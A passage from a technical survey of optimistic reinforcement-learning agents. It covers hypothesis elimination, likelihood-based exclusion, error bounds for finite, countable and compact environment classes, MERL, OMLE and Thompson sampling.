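The agent may have adopted ν* long before time t, and it has not compared hypotheses since. Sunehag and Hutter prove in Lemma 28 that a new comparison would not change the result.

Suppose the agent adopted ν* at time s, but at a later time t another remaining environment ν′ offers a higher value. Both environments predicted every reward between s and t correctly, so they agree on the discounted sum C of those rewards. At time s, the agent could have planned to follow π* until t and then switch to the best policy for ν′. In ν′, this plan would have been worth

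C + γ^(t−s) V*_ν′(h_t) > C + γ^(t−s) V^π*_ν*(h_t) = V^π*_ν*(h_s).

Since ν′ was already in the working set at time s, the agent would not have chosen ν*. In the button example, the value in ν₁ rises from 7.95 to 10 over the first five presses, while the value in the other two environments stays at 7.

The argument relies on geometric discounting, which keeps the relative weights of two future rewards the same as time passes. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent whose discounting lacks this property. At any step, the agent can move up to collect a single reward or move right to make that reward larger. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent counts only the next two rewards and weights them equally, so it always prefers to move right first and up at the next step. It makes the same choice at every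 step and never collects anything. Theorem 27 would fail for this agent even if M contained only μ and there was nothing to learn.

With geometric discounting and γ = 0.9, moving up at the first, second, third or fourth step is worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 or 0.583, respectively. The agent plans to move up at the third step, and it keeps to this plan.

Sunehag and Hutter also consider a "liberal" agent that chooses its hypothesis again at every step. It might switch between equally promising hypotheses, but this does no harm because, as with several priors, a switch never lowers the value that the agent expects. After the last removal, all remaining environments predict its rewards correctly, so it receives all the reward it expected and is optimal too.

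### A weaker condition than membership

The proof uses μ only to keep the working set from becoming empty and to ensure that some hypothesis has an optimal value of at least V*_μ(h_t). Another environment can serve both purposes if the agent's experience never refutes it and its optimal value is at least as high as μ's.

For example, suppose the true rewards are 0.9 for button Z, 0.7 for X and 0.5 for Y. Under a hypothesis that is correct about Z but assigns zero reward to X and Y, the highest achievable value is 9. An agent with only this hypothesis presses Z forever, which is optimal, and never discovers the errors about X and Y.

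Once removals have stopped, the agent's true value equals the highest value that any remaining environment offers, so the agent is optimal only if one of these environments offers V*_μ(h_t). The weaker condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

The condition holds whenever a mixture over M dominates a deterministic μ, even if μ is not in M. Suppose the agent's actions so far are followed by the actions that would be optimal in μ. By dominance, the mixture never gives the resulting percepts probability 0. Since M is finite, at least one member must predict all of them correctly. That member is still in the working set, and its optimal value is at least V*_μ(h_t).

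Suppose the agent's first action takes it permanently into either a left room that always gives a reward of 0.6 or a right room that always gives 0.8. One hypothesis is correct only about the left room, and the other is correct only about the right room. Neither is the true environment, but their equal mixture dominates it with c = ½. If the first hypothesis wrongly predicts a reward of 0.9 in the right room, the agent enters that room and receives 0.8. It then discards the first hypothesis, and the second predicts everything correctly from then on.

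This fact does not help with the theorems on dominant priors, because they require every prior in the agent's set to dominate μ. Here it is enough for the mixture to dominate μ, because the agent removes the members that fail.

### How many errors the agent can make

Theorem 27 gives no bound on T, because a false hypothesis may predict a million percepts correctly before it makes a mistake. Theorem 29 instead bounds the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than ε below V*_μ.

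If the number of steps ℓ is large enough that γ^ℓ/(1−γ) ≤ ε, all rewards after the next ℓ steps are together worth at most ε. If the current hypothesis also predicts the next ℓ percepts correctly, the agent receives every reward predicted for those steps, and only the later rewards can fall short. The agent's value under the hypothesis is at least V*_μ, so its true value is at most ε below V*_μ.

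A shortfall greater than ε can therefore occur only in the ℓ steps before an observation refutes the current hypothesis. Observations can refute at most |M| − 1 hypotheses, since they never refute μ, so there are at most (|M| − 1)ℓ such steps.

The smallest suitable ℓ is ln(1/(ε(1−γ)))/ln(1/γ), rounded up. Sunehag and Hutter use the fact that ln(1/γ) ≥ 1−γ to state a simpler bound:

(|M| − 1) × ln(1/(ε(1−γ))) / (1−γ).

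For 10 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is 9 × 46.05, or about 414 steps. The version with ln(1/γ) gives 9 × 44 = 396. (The simpler formula leaves out the rounding, so it can be too low when ε is close to the maximum value of 10.)

Reducing ε to 0.001 for greater accuracy only doubles the bound, to about 829. But the bound grows without limit as ε tends to 0, so Theorem 27 needs a separate proof.

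In the button example, the bound for three environments is about 92 steps, but the agent makes only six errors. With k presses of Y remaining, its value is 2(1 − 0.9^k) below the optimum, so the shortfall is 0.94 before the first press and 0.2 before the sixth.

The theorem counts errors but doesn't measure how much value the agent loses from each one. In the door example, an agent that opens the door and finds only zeros loses a value of 6, but this counts as one error.

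The bound is proportional to |M| − 1, and in some classes the agent does need a separate test for each false hypothesis. Suppose one of ten buttons always gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and the class has one environment for each button that could be the rewarding one. Pressing a wrong button rules out only one environment, so the agent may need nine wrong presses. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) proves a lower bound for finite classes, which may include random environments. It shows that no algorithm can avoid this roughly linear growth in every class.

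Sunehag and Hutter's theorems under dominance are less precise. They show that the agent's shortfall tends to zero, but it may never reach zero, and the theorems do not bound the number of large errors the agent makes first. They also require the assumption that some prior is optimistic, whereas having the true environment in the class guarantees this for the elimination algorithm. The algorithm's guarantee is exact because its surviving hypotheses make no errors along the agent's path, while a dominant prior's predictions may only approach the truth.

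### Laws

A bound proportional to the number of environments is of little use when the class is very large. Sunehag and Hutter improve it by building environments from laws. They describe each percept as a list of features, one of which is the reward. Given the history and the next action, a law predicts some or all of these features.

A set of laws defines an environment if it meets two conditions:

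- It is complete, meaning that in every situation at least one law predicts each feature.
- It is coherent, meaning that its laws never contradict each other.

Coherence lets the agent permanently discard a law after one wrong prediction. If two laws in a set could disagree, the environment would sometimes follow one and sometimes the other, so a wrong prediction by one law would not refute the environment.

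An observation that refutes an environment also refutes at least one of the laws that define that environment. Let L be the total number of laws and l the smallest number that can define a complete environment. The laws that define μ never fail, and there are at least l of them, so observations can refute at most L − l laws. Theorem 36 therefore replaces |M| − 1 in the error bound with L − l.

For example, suppose each environment produces the same percept at every step, and that percept is a list of ten binary features. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such environments. A law gives the value of one feature, so 20 laws generate all of these environments, and each environment uses 10 of them. The new theorem allows at most 10 contradictions, while the old one allowed 1,023. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the bound on errors falls from about 47,100 steps to about 460.

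Both limits are far higher than necessary for this example, because the first percept reveals all ten features. The limit of 10 is exact in a similar example, where the agent opens one of ten boxes at each step. Each box either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives a reward of 0. Each box has two laws, one for each possible reward, so there are again 20 laws and 1,024 environments. If every box gives 0, the optimistic agent opens each of them once, and its current hypothesis fails ten times.

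The agent behaves the same way whether it eliminates laws or environments, because an environment contradicts the history exactly when one of its laws does. Using laws gives a better count of the possible failures and lets the agent store 20 laws instead of 1,024 environments. In a shorter paper from the same year, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) use the term "factorization" for laws that cover only some features and "localization" for laws that apply only in some contexts. The ten-feature example uses factorization, and the boxes use localization.

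Deterministic Markov decision processes also have this structure. With 5 states, 2 actions and known rewards, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible environments. Each law specifies which state follows a particular state and action, so 50 laws are enough to describe all these environments. Each environment uses 10 of the laws, so there are at most 40 to refute.

But some classes have no useful structure. One can always treat each environment as its own law, and then L − l is |M| − 1, as before.

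In *Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes*, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) combine laws with statistical correlations. In their example, a law predicts that an agent will reach the coffee machine if it walks to the kitchen. No law predicts whether the machine will be crowded, so the agent estimates this from other features, such as whether it is after five on a Friday. Only wrong deterministic predictions count as contradictions, so the error bound still depends on the number of laws.

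Hypotheses can also be about values instead of environments. Wen and Van Roy (2013), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*, study an agent that repeats a deterministic task of fixed length. Each hypothesis specifies the best total reward available after every action in every state. The agent acts on the most optimistic hypothesis that fits its experience. If the class contains the true value function, the agent does worse than optimal in at most as many episodes as the class's eluder dimension. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of state–action pairs in which the values of earlier pairs never determine the value of the next one. When the hypotheses are weighted sums of fixed functions, the bound is proportional to the number of those functions, even though the class is infinite.

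Wen and Van Roy also show how much optimism can help. In their example, the agent starts at one end of a row of n states and gets a reward only if it moves towards the other end at every step. An agent that explores at random needs an expected 2^(n−1) episodes to find the reward, or about 524,000 for 20 states. With optimistic initial estimates, the loss grows only in proportion to n.

### Adding environments over time

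If M is countably infinite, the agent cannot compare all members of M at once. Sunehag and Hutter therefore add members one at a time to a finite working set, using the same kind of growing budget N(t) as for countable lists of priors.

Theorem 45 covers the case γ = 0, where only the next reward matters. The agent counts the steps at which environments in its working set predict different rewards for the action it chooses. Each such step refutes at least one of these environments. The agent adds the next environment whenever this count is below N(t).

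As before, the budget eventually allows every environment on the list, including μ, into the working set, because a finite working set can produce only finitely many disagreements. Let C be the number of steps before μ enters. After that, the agent can make an error only at a step where its hypotheses disagree. If they all agree about the chosen action, μ agrees too, so the reward is as high as predicted, and no action in μ yields more. The number of errors is therefore at most the number of disagreements plus C.

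To control the average, Sunehag and Hutter let the agent introduce at most N(t) environments by time t. Once μ is in the working set, the number of disagreements stays below N(t). If N(t)/t tends to 0, the fraction of steps with errors also tends to 0, and the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal.

A budget that grows slowly leads to fewer errors after μ enters but may delay its entry. With N(t) = √t, the agent introduces at most 1,000 environments in the first million steps, and if μ is 50th on the list, it cannot enter before step 2,500. With N(t) = log₂ t, the agent introduces at most 19 environments in the first million steps, but the same μ cannot enter before step 2⁵⁰ (more than 10¹⁵).

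The agent can't stop adding environments, because it usually has no way to know that μ has already entered. Suppose one button always gives a reward of 0.6 and a second always gives 0. In each new environment, the second button gives 1 from the time the environment is added, so each addition leads the agent to press it once and lose 0.6. With N(t) = √t, the agent can make 1,000 such presses in the first million steps, for an average loss of 0.0006 per step. The average loss tends to 0, but the agent keeps making these errors forever.

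Sunehag and Hutter note that when γ > 0, adding an environment can also interrupt a plan the agent is following. Each environment added after μ can then cause up to twice as many errors as a refutation, or about 92 for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. With N(t) = √t, these errors make up at most 9.2% of the first million steps and 0.92% of the first hundred million.

For some countable classes, no agent is exactly optimal from some time on in every environment. Lattimore and Hutter prove that with geometric discounting, no agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

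### When the class does not contain the truth

Without μ in the class, the working set can become empty. In the button example with three environments, suppose X actually gives a reward of 0.7 for the first 100 presses and 0.6 afterwards. The agent removes ν₁ after its sixth press of Y and then starts pressing X. The 101st press of X refutes both remaining environments, and the algorithm ends without specifying the agent's next action.

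A false hypothesis can also survive while a better option goes untried. Suppose X and Y give the rewards ν₃ predicts, but Z gives 0.9. The agent presses Y six times and then X forever, for a value of 7 when 9 is available. Every reward after the sixth matches its predictions, so it has no evidence that anything is wrong. The loss equals the difference between V*_μ and the highest value achievable under any surviving hypothesis. It can be as large as 10 if the agent's only hypothesis is that no button ever gives a reward, the button it presses gives none, and another always gives 1.

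Adding a hypothesis that is nearly right may not help. Suppose the class also contains ν₄, in which Z gives a reward of 0.95 and X and Y give the same rewards as in ν₃. The agent adopts ν₄, presses Z and receives 0.9. This refutes all four environments, because none of them predicted exactly 0.9, and leaves the agent with no hypothesis under which to choose Z, even though Z is the best button.

Wen and Van Roy prevent this kind of collapse by ranking the constraints that experience places on the value function. The agent applies the constraints with the lowest upper bounds first and skips any that would rule out every remaining hypothesis. For classes that do not contain the true value function, Wen and Van Roy prove performance guarantees only when the designer sorts states and actions into fixed groups and every hypothesis gives all members of a group the same value.

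Adding hypotheses over time can make the other failure temporary. Sunehag and Hutter compare this process to science, where a wrong theory may last a long time if it is useful and the experiments it leads to never contradict it. In the button example, a new environment in which Z gives a reward of 0.9 would have a value of 9, so the agent would press Z as soon as it adopted this hypothesis.

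## Finite stochastic classes that contain the truth

Unlike a deterministic environment, a stochastic one usually gives every percept a nonzero probability, so observations seldom rule it out completely. In the lever example, suppose ν₂ is true and 100 pulls of lever A return 40 rewards. The probability of this sequence under ν₁ is only about 3 × 10^(−17) times its probability under ν₂, but it is not zero. An optimistic agent that removes only impossible hypotheses therefore keeps ν₁ and pulls lever A forever, although lever B is better.

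Sunehag and Hutter solve this problem with an agent that also drops hypotheses that have become implausible. They still assume that the class M is finite and contains μ.

### The exclusion rule

The designer chooses a threshold z between 0 and 1. The agent starts with the whole class as its working set and repeats these steps:

1. Find the environment in the working set that offers the highest value from the current history, and take the first action of its best policy.
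2. After the percept, compute each environment's likelihood, which is the probability it gives to all the percepts so far, given the actions.
3. Remove every environment whose likelihood is at most z times the highest likelihood in the working set.

In the lever example, each zero from lever A divides the ratio of ν₁'s likelihood to ν₂'s by 3, and each reward doubles it. With z = 0.01, five zeros in a row are enough to remove ν₁, since 1/3⁵ = 1/243 is less than 0.01. The agent then switches to lever B. In a deterministic class, every likelihood is 0 or 1, so the rule removes exactly the environments that are inconsistent with the history, whatever the value of z.

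The agent has to compare hypotheses at every step because the value under a stochastic hypothesis can fall while the hypothesis remains plausible. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, a fair coin flip determines whether all later rewards are 1 or 0. If the flip gives 0, the value under this hypothesis drops to 0, but the hypothesis's likelihood only halves.

Theorem 37 states that if μ is in M, then with probability at least 1 − z(|M| − 1) there is, for every ε > 0, a finite time T such that

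V^π°_μ(h_t) > V*_μ(h_t) − ε for all t ≥ T.

For 10 environments and z = 0.01, this probability is at least 1 − 9 × 0.01 = 0.91. Strong asymptotic optimality requires convergence with probability 1, so the theorem does not quite establish it.

### The risk of excluding the truth

The agent excludes μ only if some other environment's likelihood reaches 1/z times that of μ. By Doob's martingale inequality, the probability under μ that a given environment ν ever does this is at most z. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gives a short proof, which considers every history at which the ratio ν/μ first reaches 1/z. Each of these histories has a probability under μ of at most z times its probability under ν. None of them is a continuation of another, so their probabilities under ν add up to at most 1. Their probabilities under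 μ therefore add up to at most z.

There are |M| − 1 environments that could displace μ, so the total risk is at most z(|M| − 1).

The risk can be exactly this large. In a variant of the door example, the agent sees a number from 1 to 100 before it first chooses between the door and the safe action. The true environment μ draws the number uniformly. Nine false environments each produce a different number from 1 to 9 with certainty, and in all nine the door leads only to zero rewards. With probability 0.09, the number is between 1 and 9. The likelihood of μ is then 0.01 times that of the false environment that produces the number, so the agent excludes μ. It takes the safe action forever and gets a value of 6, although 10 is available.

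The agent never detects this mistake. Both environments give the same probabilities to the safe action's rewards, so their relative likelihood no longer changes. Even a rule that readmitted environments when their likelihood recovered would not readmit μ.

### What a smaller threshold costs

A smaller z reduces this risk but keeps false hypotheses in the working set for longer. In the lever example with ν₂ true, each pull of lever A lowers the logarithm of the ratio ν₁/ν₂ by 0.38 on average. The ratio must fall to z before the agent stops pulling lever A.

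| z | Minimum probability of keeping μ among 10 environments | Average pulls of lever A before the ratio ν₁/ν₂ reaches z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 to 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 12 to 15 |
| 0.001 | 0.991 | 18 to 21 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9991 | 24 to 27 |

Dividing z by 10 reduces the bound on the risk tenfold and adds about six pulls, each of which lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.1. The delay is proportional to ln(1/z), so even large classes need not make it much longer. A class of 1,001 environments needs z = 0.00009 for the same guarantee of 0.91, which only doubles ln(1/z) from 4.6 to 9.3.

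Lattimore and colleagues derive a more general limit of this kind. The total prediction error that a false environment ν can make before its likelihood falls below z times that of the true environment μ also grows like ln(1/z). The likelihood may take arbitrarily long to fall that far, since ν and μ can make identical predictions for any length of time.

Sunehag and Hutter also use a test that compares each environment with the mixture ξ instead of the most likely environment. The probability that the likelihood of the true environment μ ever falls to a fraction δ of ξ's is at most δ, however many environments there are. With 10 equally weighted environments and δ = 0.09, the agent drops an environment when its posterior weight falls below 0.009. They note that the two tests differ only by a constant factor, which depends on the prior weights.

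### The generalised merging lemma

To prove the theorem, one must also show that the false environments left in the working set do no lasting harm. This follows from a lemma of Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*. For any environment ν and any policy, at least one of the following happens with μ-probability 1:

- The likelihood ratio ν/μ tends to 0.
- The predictions of ν about the whole future merge with those of μ.

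The Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers the case where the ratio has a positive limit with probability 1. Hutter's lemma also covers environments where chance determines whether the limit is positive. Suppose ν and μ assign the same probabilities to all later percepts if the first percept is 1, but treat later percepts as flips of coins with different biases if the first is 0. The ratio then has a positive limit if the first percept is 1, and tends to 0 otherwise. A designer therefore can't sort the class in advance into environments that the agent will be able to tell apart from μ and environments that it won't.

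The proof reduces the general case to the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. Let B be the event that the ratio ν/μ has a positive limit, and suppose B has probability p > 0 under μ. Let μ′ be μ conditioned on B.

- The original μ dominates μ′ with c = p, so the predictions of μ merge with those of μ′.
- If an event has probability 0 under ν, the part of it inside B has probability 0 under μ, because the ratio has a positive limit there. So μ′ is absolutely continuous with respect to ν, and the predictions of ν also merge with those of μ′.

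Since both merge with μ′, they merge with each other on almost every history in B. Outside B, the ratio tends to 0 with probability 1.

Hutter used the lemma to study minimum description length (MDL) prediction, which selects the single hypothesis with the best combination of simplicity and likelihood. The selected hypothesis may keep changing forever, because the likelihood ratio of two hypotheses can oscillate around the point where the selection switches. MDL's predictions and its estimates of a fixed policy's value still merge with the true ones. But Hutter warns that following the policy with the highest estimated value is often a bad idea because it explores too little.

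### How optimism completes the proof

Suppose the agent never excludes μ. If the ratio ν/μ tends to 0, it eventually falls below z, and the agent excludes ν. Any environment that stays in the working set forever must therefore merge with μ. Since M is finite, after some finite time all the remaining environments assign nearly the same probabilities to the agent's future as μ does. The value of the agent's policy in each of them is then within some small δ of its value in μ.

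The rest of the argument is the same as for several dominant priors, except that the highest value in the working set is at least V*_μ(h_t) because μ is in the set. The agent is therefore within Bδ of optimal, where B = 1/(1−γ). An unlikely series of percepts could still cause another exclusion and lower that highest value. But after the last exclusion on the agent's actual history, the probability of a further one tends to 0, so its effect on the value does too.

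As in the deterministic case, a class that contains μ needs no separate optimism assumption, as long as the agent does not remove μ. Under dominance, every prior merges with the truth, so the agent has no reason to exclude any, and excluding one might remove the prior that is optimistic about μ. Under realizability, a false environment like ν₁ may never merge with the truth, so the agent has to remove it. Because the evidence is noisy, a rule that can remove false environments may also remove the true one.

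### How many errors a learner needs

Theorem 37 does not bound the number of errors the agent makes before T. In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore and colleagues prove such a bound for another agent, Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning (MERL). An error is again a step at which the agent's value is more than ε below optimal. The bound is called the sample complexity, and the total number of errors exceeds it with probability less than δ, whichever environment in the class is true.

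MERL considers the optimal policies of all the environments in its working set. It looks for the policy whose value differs most between two of these environments, counting only rewards in the next

d = ln(8/((1−γ)ε)) / (1−γ)

steps. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, d is about 67. If the difference is greater than ε/4, MERL follows that policy for d steps and compares the reward it receives with the two predictions. Otherwise, it follows the optimal policy for the first environment in its list. This is safe because all the remaining environments then nearly agree about the values of the relevant policies.

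No history occurs twice in a general environment, so an agent can't estimate the probability of each outcome from its frequency, as it can when it returns to the same state many times in a Markov decision process. MERL instead keeps a running total for each environment of how far the rewards fell short of that environment's high predictions or exceeded its low ones. Each test adds zero on average to the true environment's total. For at least one of the two environments in every test, the total rises on average by at least some minimum amount. MERL removes an environment when its total after n tests is larger than chance would explain, using a threshold that grows roughly like √n.

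Up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of errors is at most

|M| / (ε²(1−γ)³) × ln²( |M| / (δε(1−γ)) ).

Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to the number of environments. Halving ε makes it four times as large, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it a thousand times as large. In the deterministic case, the bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, because a single wrong percept rules out an environment. In the stochastic case, the agent needs many noisy observations to detect a small difference in average reward.

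With 10 environments, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.09, the explicit bound is more than 10¹⁵ steps, compared with 414 for a deterministic class. A constant of 65,536 in the proof causes much of the difference, so the bound is more useful for showing how the difficulty grows than for predicting how long learning will take.

Lattimore and colleagues derive their lower bound from a Markov decision process with four states and one action for each environment in the class. In each environment, a different action is slightly better than the rest. The agent has to test every action many times to find the best one, and this requires on the order of

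|M| / (ε²(1−γ)³) × ln(1/δ)

errors. The upper and lower bounds match except for logarithmic factors.

The upper bound is far too high for some classes, however. If M covers all Markov decision processes with a given number of states, MERL's bound grows exponentially with that number, while the bounds for specialised algorithms grow at most quadratically. MERL's bound counts each environment separately, even though learning about one state rules out many environments at once.

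An agent that enters a trap makes no further errors, and Lattimore and colleagues note that in some classes the algorithm with the fewest errors would enter one. MERL would not, so its bound is worse in those classes. They regard this as a failure of the error-counting criterion rather than of MERL.

### An optimistic version of MERL

Sunehag and Hutter consider MERL irrational because it explores wherever its hypotheses disagree most, even when the option it tests is unattractive. They give the example of testing an option worth between 0 and 0.3 when another is sure to give 0.9. As published, MERL avoids this particular mistake, because it tests only policies that are optimal in some remaining environment. But the objection applies to less extreme cases. Suppose γ is 0 and two environments remain:

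| Environment | Expected reward from X | Expected reward from Y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0 | 0.8 |

MERL tests X because the predictions differ by 0.6 for X and by only 0.3 for Y. An optimistic agent chooses Y because it might give a reward of 0.8. The agent can also learn from Y which environment is true, and its expected reward while learning is never below 0.5.

Sunehag and Hutter's version keeps MERL's rule for removing environments but always takes the most optimistic action. For γ = 0, Theorem 41 states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of errors is at most proportional to

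|M|/ε² × ln²(1/δ),

again up to logarithmic factors. If the remaining environments agree about the chosen action to within ε/4, its true expected reward is within ε/4 of the highest reward that any of them promises. That is at least as high as the best reward in μ, so the agent does not make an error. Every error therefore occurs during a test, and MERL's analysis limits the number of tests. Unlike MERL, the optimistic agent may keep environments that are badly wrong about actions it never takes.

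They conjecture that the optimistic version also matches MERL's bound for γ between 0 and 1. They expect this to be even harder to prove than the original result, since Lattimore and colleagues designed MERL to make a proof possible. They also believe a similar bound holds for the agent in Theorem 37, which excludes environments by likelihood. That agent learns from all its observations, whereas MERL and its optimistic version learn only from rewards.

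### Compact classes

A class of environments with an unknown probability as a parameter is infinite. Algorithms for finite classes can still handle it if it is compact, because finitely many balls of any chosen radius then cover it. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference in value over all policies and histories. Their modified MERL keeps a running total for each ball and removes whole balls. The same bound holds with |M| replaced by the number of balls of radius ε, except that an error now means a shortfall of more than 2ε.

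The number of balls can be very large. Suppose the agent has k levers, each with an unknown fixed probability of paying 1, and γ is 0.9. If two environments' probabilities differ by at most 0.005 for each lever, their values differ by at most 0.5 under any policy. We can therefore cover the class with 100^k balls of radius 0.5 by using 100 evenly spaced probabilities per lever. For 10 levers, that is 10²⁰ balls, although the agent could learn about each lever separately.

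Sunehag and Hutter suggest covering the class with balls of radius ε/2 and running a finite algorithm on their centres to an accuracy of ε/2. This works best with a reward-based test, because the true environment is usually not one of the centres. A centre might predict every reward correctly but get the colour of an irrelevant lamp wrong. Its distance from the truth is then 0, but a likelihood-based test would exclude it as soon as the lamp came on.

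*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* measures the distance between environments by total variation over the whole future. Its agent keeps the environments that pass the likelihood test and every environment within some radius of those. If the radius shrinks to 0 but the true environment μ stays in the set with probability p, and the likelihood ratios converge, the agent is asymptotically optimal with probability p. The paper gives Markov decision processes with a fixed number of states as an example of a compact class, but this class is not compact under total variation distance. Any two coins with different biases are at distance 1 because their long-run frequencies differ, so no finite number of small balls covers all coins.

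### Likelihood tests in structured classes

Later work combines the likelihood test with assumptions about structure. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) introduces optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), an algorithm that works in episodes, so the agent can start again after a mistake. Before each episode, OMLE finds the models whose log-likelihood is within β of the highest in the class. It then selects the one with the highest achievable expected reward and follows that model's best policy during the episode. This is the same test as before with β = ln(1/z), so z = 0.01 corresponds to β ≈ 4.6. The designer chooses β so that the true model stays in the set with a prescribed probability.

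*Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) proves that the OMLE algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy from a polynomial number of samples in many structured classes. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to learn with hidden states grows exponentially with episode length. One way to avoid this is to assume that different beliefs about the hidden state lead to different predictions about observations. The results also cover some classes with infinitely many possible observations. *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory* (2026) adapts the algorithm to quantum systems whose hidden state carries over from one step to the next.

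These results bound how much experience the agent needs, but not how much computation. A simple implementation of OMLE would have to find the best policy for each model in a fine covering of the plausible set, and the number of these models can grow exponentially with the number of hidden states.

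## Countable and universal classes: which agents learn to act optimally

The error bounds for finite classes grow with the number of environments, so they do not extend to a class as large as the set of all computable environments. Most guarantees for such classes concern only the long run. In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter proved limits on how strong these guarantees can be. Their paper and later ones on these agents multiply values by 1−γ, so values run from 0 to 1 and a constant reward of ½ has value ½.

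### Limits for deterministic policies

No deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, provided the discount function is computable. The proof starts with an environment μ in which the action "up" always pays ½ and "down" always pays 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a policy's value at the start of three consecutive downs is at most 0.9³ × ½, or about 0.36. The value of a strongly asymptotically optimal policy must converge to ½, so after some time T it never takes down three times in a row.

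Let ν be identical to μ until T. After that, the third consecutive down gives reward 1, as does every later down. The policy produces the same history in both environments and never receives the higher reward. Its value stays at or below ½, while always choosing down has value 0.81. ν is computable even if the policy is not, because it depends on the policy only through the number T.

A weakly optimal policy can keep making such runs as long as they become rare. Whether that is enough depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that weights the reward at step k by 1/(k(k+1)). The weights from step t onwards add up to 1/t, so at step 1,000 half of the remaining weight lies beyond step 2,000. Suppose up gives a reward of ½ and down gives ¼, but a run of downs from some step t to step 2t might unlock a reward of 1. To test this, the agent must choose down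 for as many steps as it has already taken. Running this test infinitely often would repeatedly pull its average value at least 1/64 below the optimum. A weakly optimal policy must therefore eventually stop testing, and it then misses the reward in an environment where a later run would unlock it. So with this discount function, no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.

Under geometric discounting the horizon stays fixed, and Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that is weakly optimal with probability 1. It picks the first environment consistent with the history from a list of the whole class, and acts as if that environment were the true one. At each step t, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/t, and the burst lasts about ln t steps. It explores for only about 100 of its first million steps.

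Because μ ∈ M and no observation refutes μ, the agent never moves past μ in the list. It therefore settles on some environment ν, which may differ from μ. If ν's best policy remained poor for a fixed fraction of the time, infinitely many bursts would start at moments when it was poor. Each burst would have some fixed chance of copying μ's best policy for long enough to refute ν, so one would eventually refute it, and the agent would not have settled on ν.

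This can take an extremely long time. With two actions and γ = 0.9, exposing a shortfall of 0.1 may require the random actions to match μ's best policy for 22 steps. Each burst has about a one in four million chance of doing so, and the expected number of bursts by step t is only about ln t.

### Thompson sampling

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study an agent for any countable class, including classes of stochastic environments. It repeats two steps:

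1. Draw an environment at random, using the current weights as probabilities.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, which is the number of steps after which less than a fraction ε_t of the discount weight remains.

For γ = 0.9 and ε_t = 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps. The designer lets ε_t shrink to 0, so the horizon slowly lengthens.

In the lever example, the Bayes-optimal agent stops pulling lever A after four zeros, when the true environment ν₁ has weight 1/82. In the same position, Thompson sampling selects ν₁ once in 82 draws on average. When it does, it pulls lever A 44 times and receives about 35 rewards, which typically raises the weight of ν₁ above 0.999.

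Leike and colleagues prove that the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected shortfall V*_μ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t) tends to 0 for every μ in M. Equivalently, the probability that the shortfall exceeds any fixed positive amount tends to 0. The theorem allows any discount function with a finite sum, including the one under which no deterministic policy is weakly optimal.

Large shortfalls can still recur forever. Suppose ν₂ is the true environment, so that lever B is better. While the agent pulls B, the weights don't change, so each new draw has the same nonzero chance of being ν₁, and eventually the agent draws it. It then spends a whole horizon on lever A, which lowers its value by about 0.1. Each such episode makes ν₁ less likely, so the episodes become rarer, but they never stop, and the agent is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal.

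Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but convergence in mean does not imply weak asymptotic optimality. For example, an agent could have, for each k, an independent 1/k chance of performing badly from step 2^k to step 2^(k+1). The chance of bad performance at any given step tends to 0. But with probability 1 there are infinitely many bad stretches, and each one makes up half of the agent's life by the time it ends.

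The proof uses μ ∈ M to show that the agent keeps trying μ's best policy. With probability 1, the weight of μ stays above some positive number w. The agent therefore has a chance of at least w² of drawing μ twice in a row, which covers a plan that runs from one horizon into the next. The error in predicting the results of μ's best policy is at most 1/w² times the error in predicting the agent's own future. If w is 0.1 and the agent predicts its own future to within 0.0001, it predicts the results of μ's best policy to within 0.01. The same reasoning applies to every other environment that keeps a positive weight. Eventually, μ's best policy and the best policy for any such environment each have nearly the same value in that environment as in μ. So whichever of these environments the agent draws, the best policy for that environment is nearly optimal in μ.

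Dominance cannot replace membership here. In the door example, Thompson sampling with the class {μ, μ′} soon draws μ and opens the door. With the class {ξ}, where ξ is the equal mixture of the two, it always draws ξ and so never opens the door, even though ξ dominates μ.

Leike and colleagues also bound the agent's regret, the expected reward it gives up compared with the best policy chosen with knowledge of the environment. If the environment always lets the agent recover from mistakes and the discount function meets some minor conditions, regret grows more slowly than time, so the average regret per step tends to 0.

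### BayesExp

Thompson sampling explores as a side effect of its random draws. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) instead combine the Bayes-optimal policy with a separate exploring policy. They prove error bounds that match the worst case for a very general class of environments, and show that the algorithm adapts when the environment is easier.

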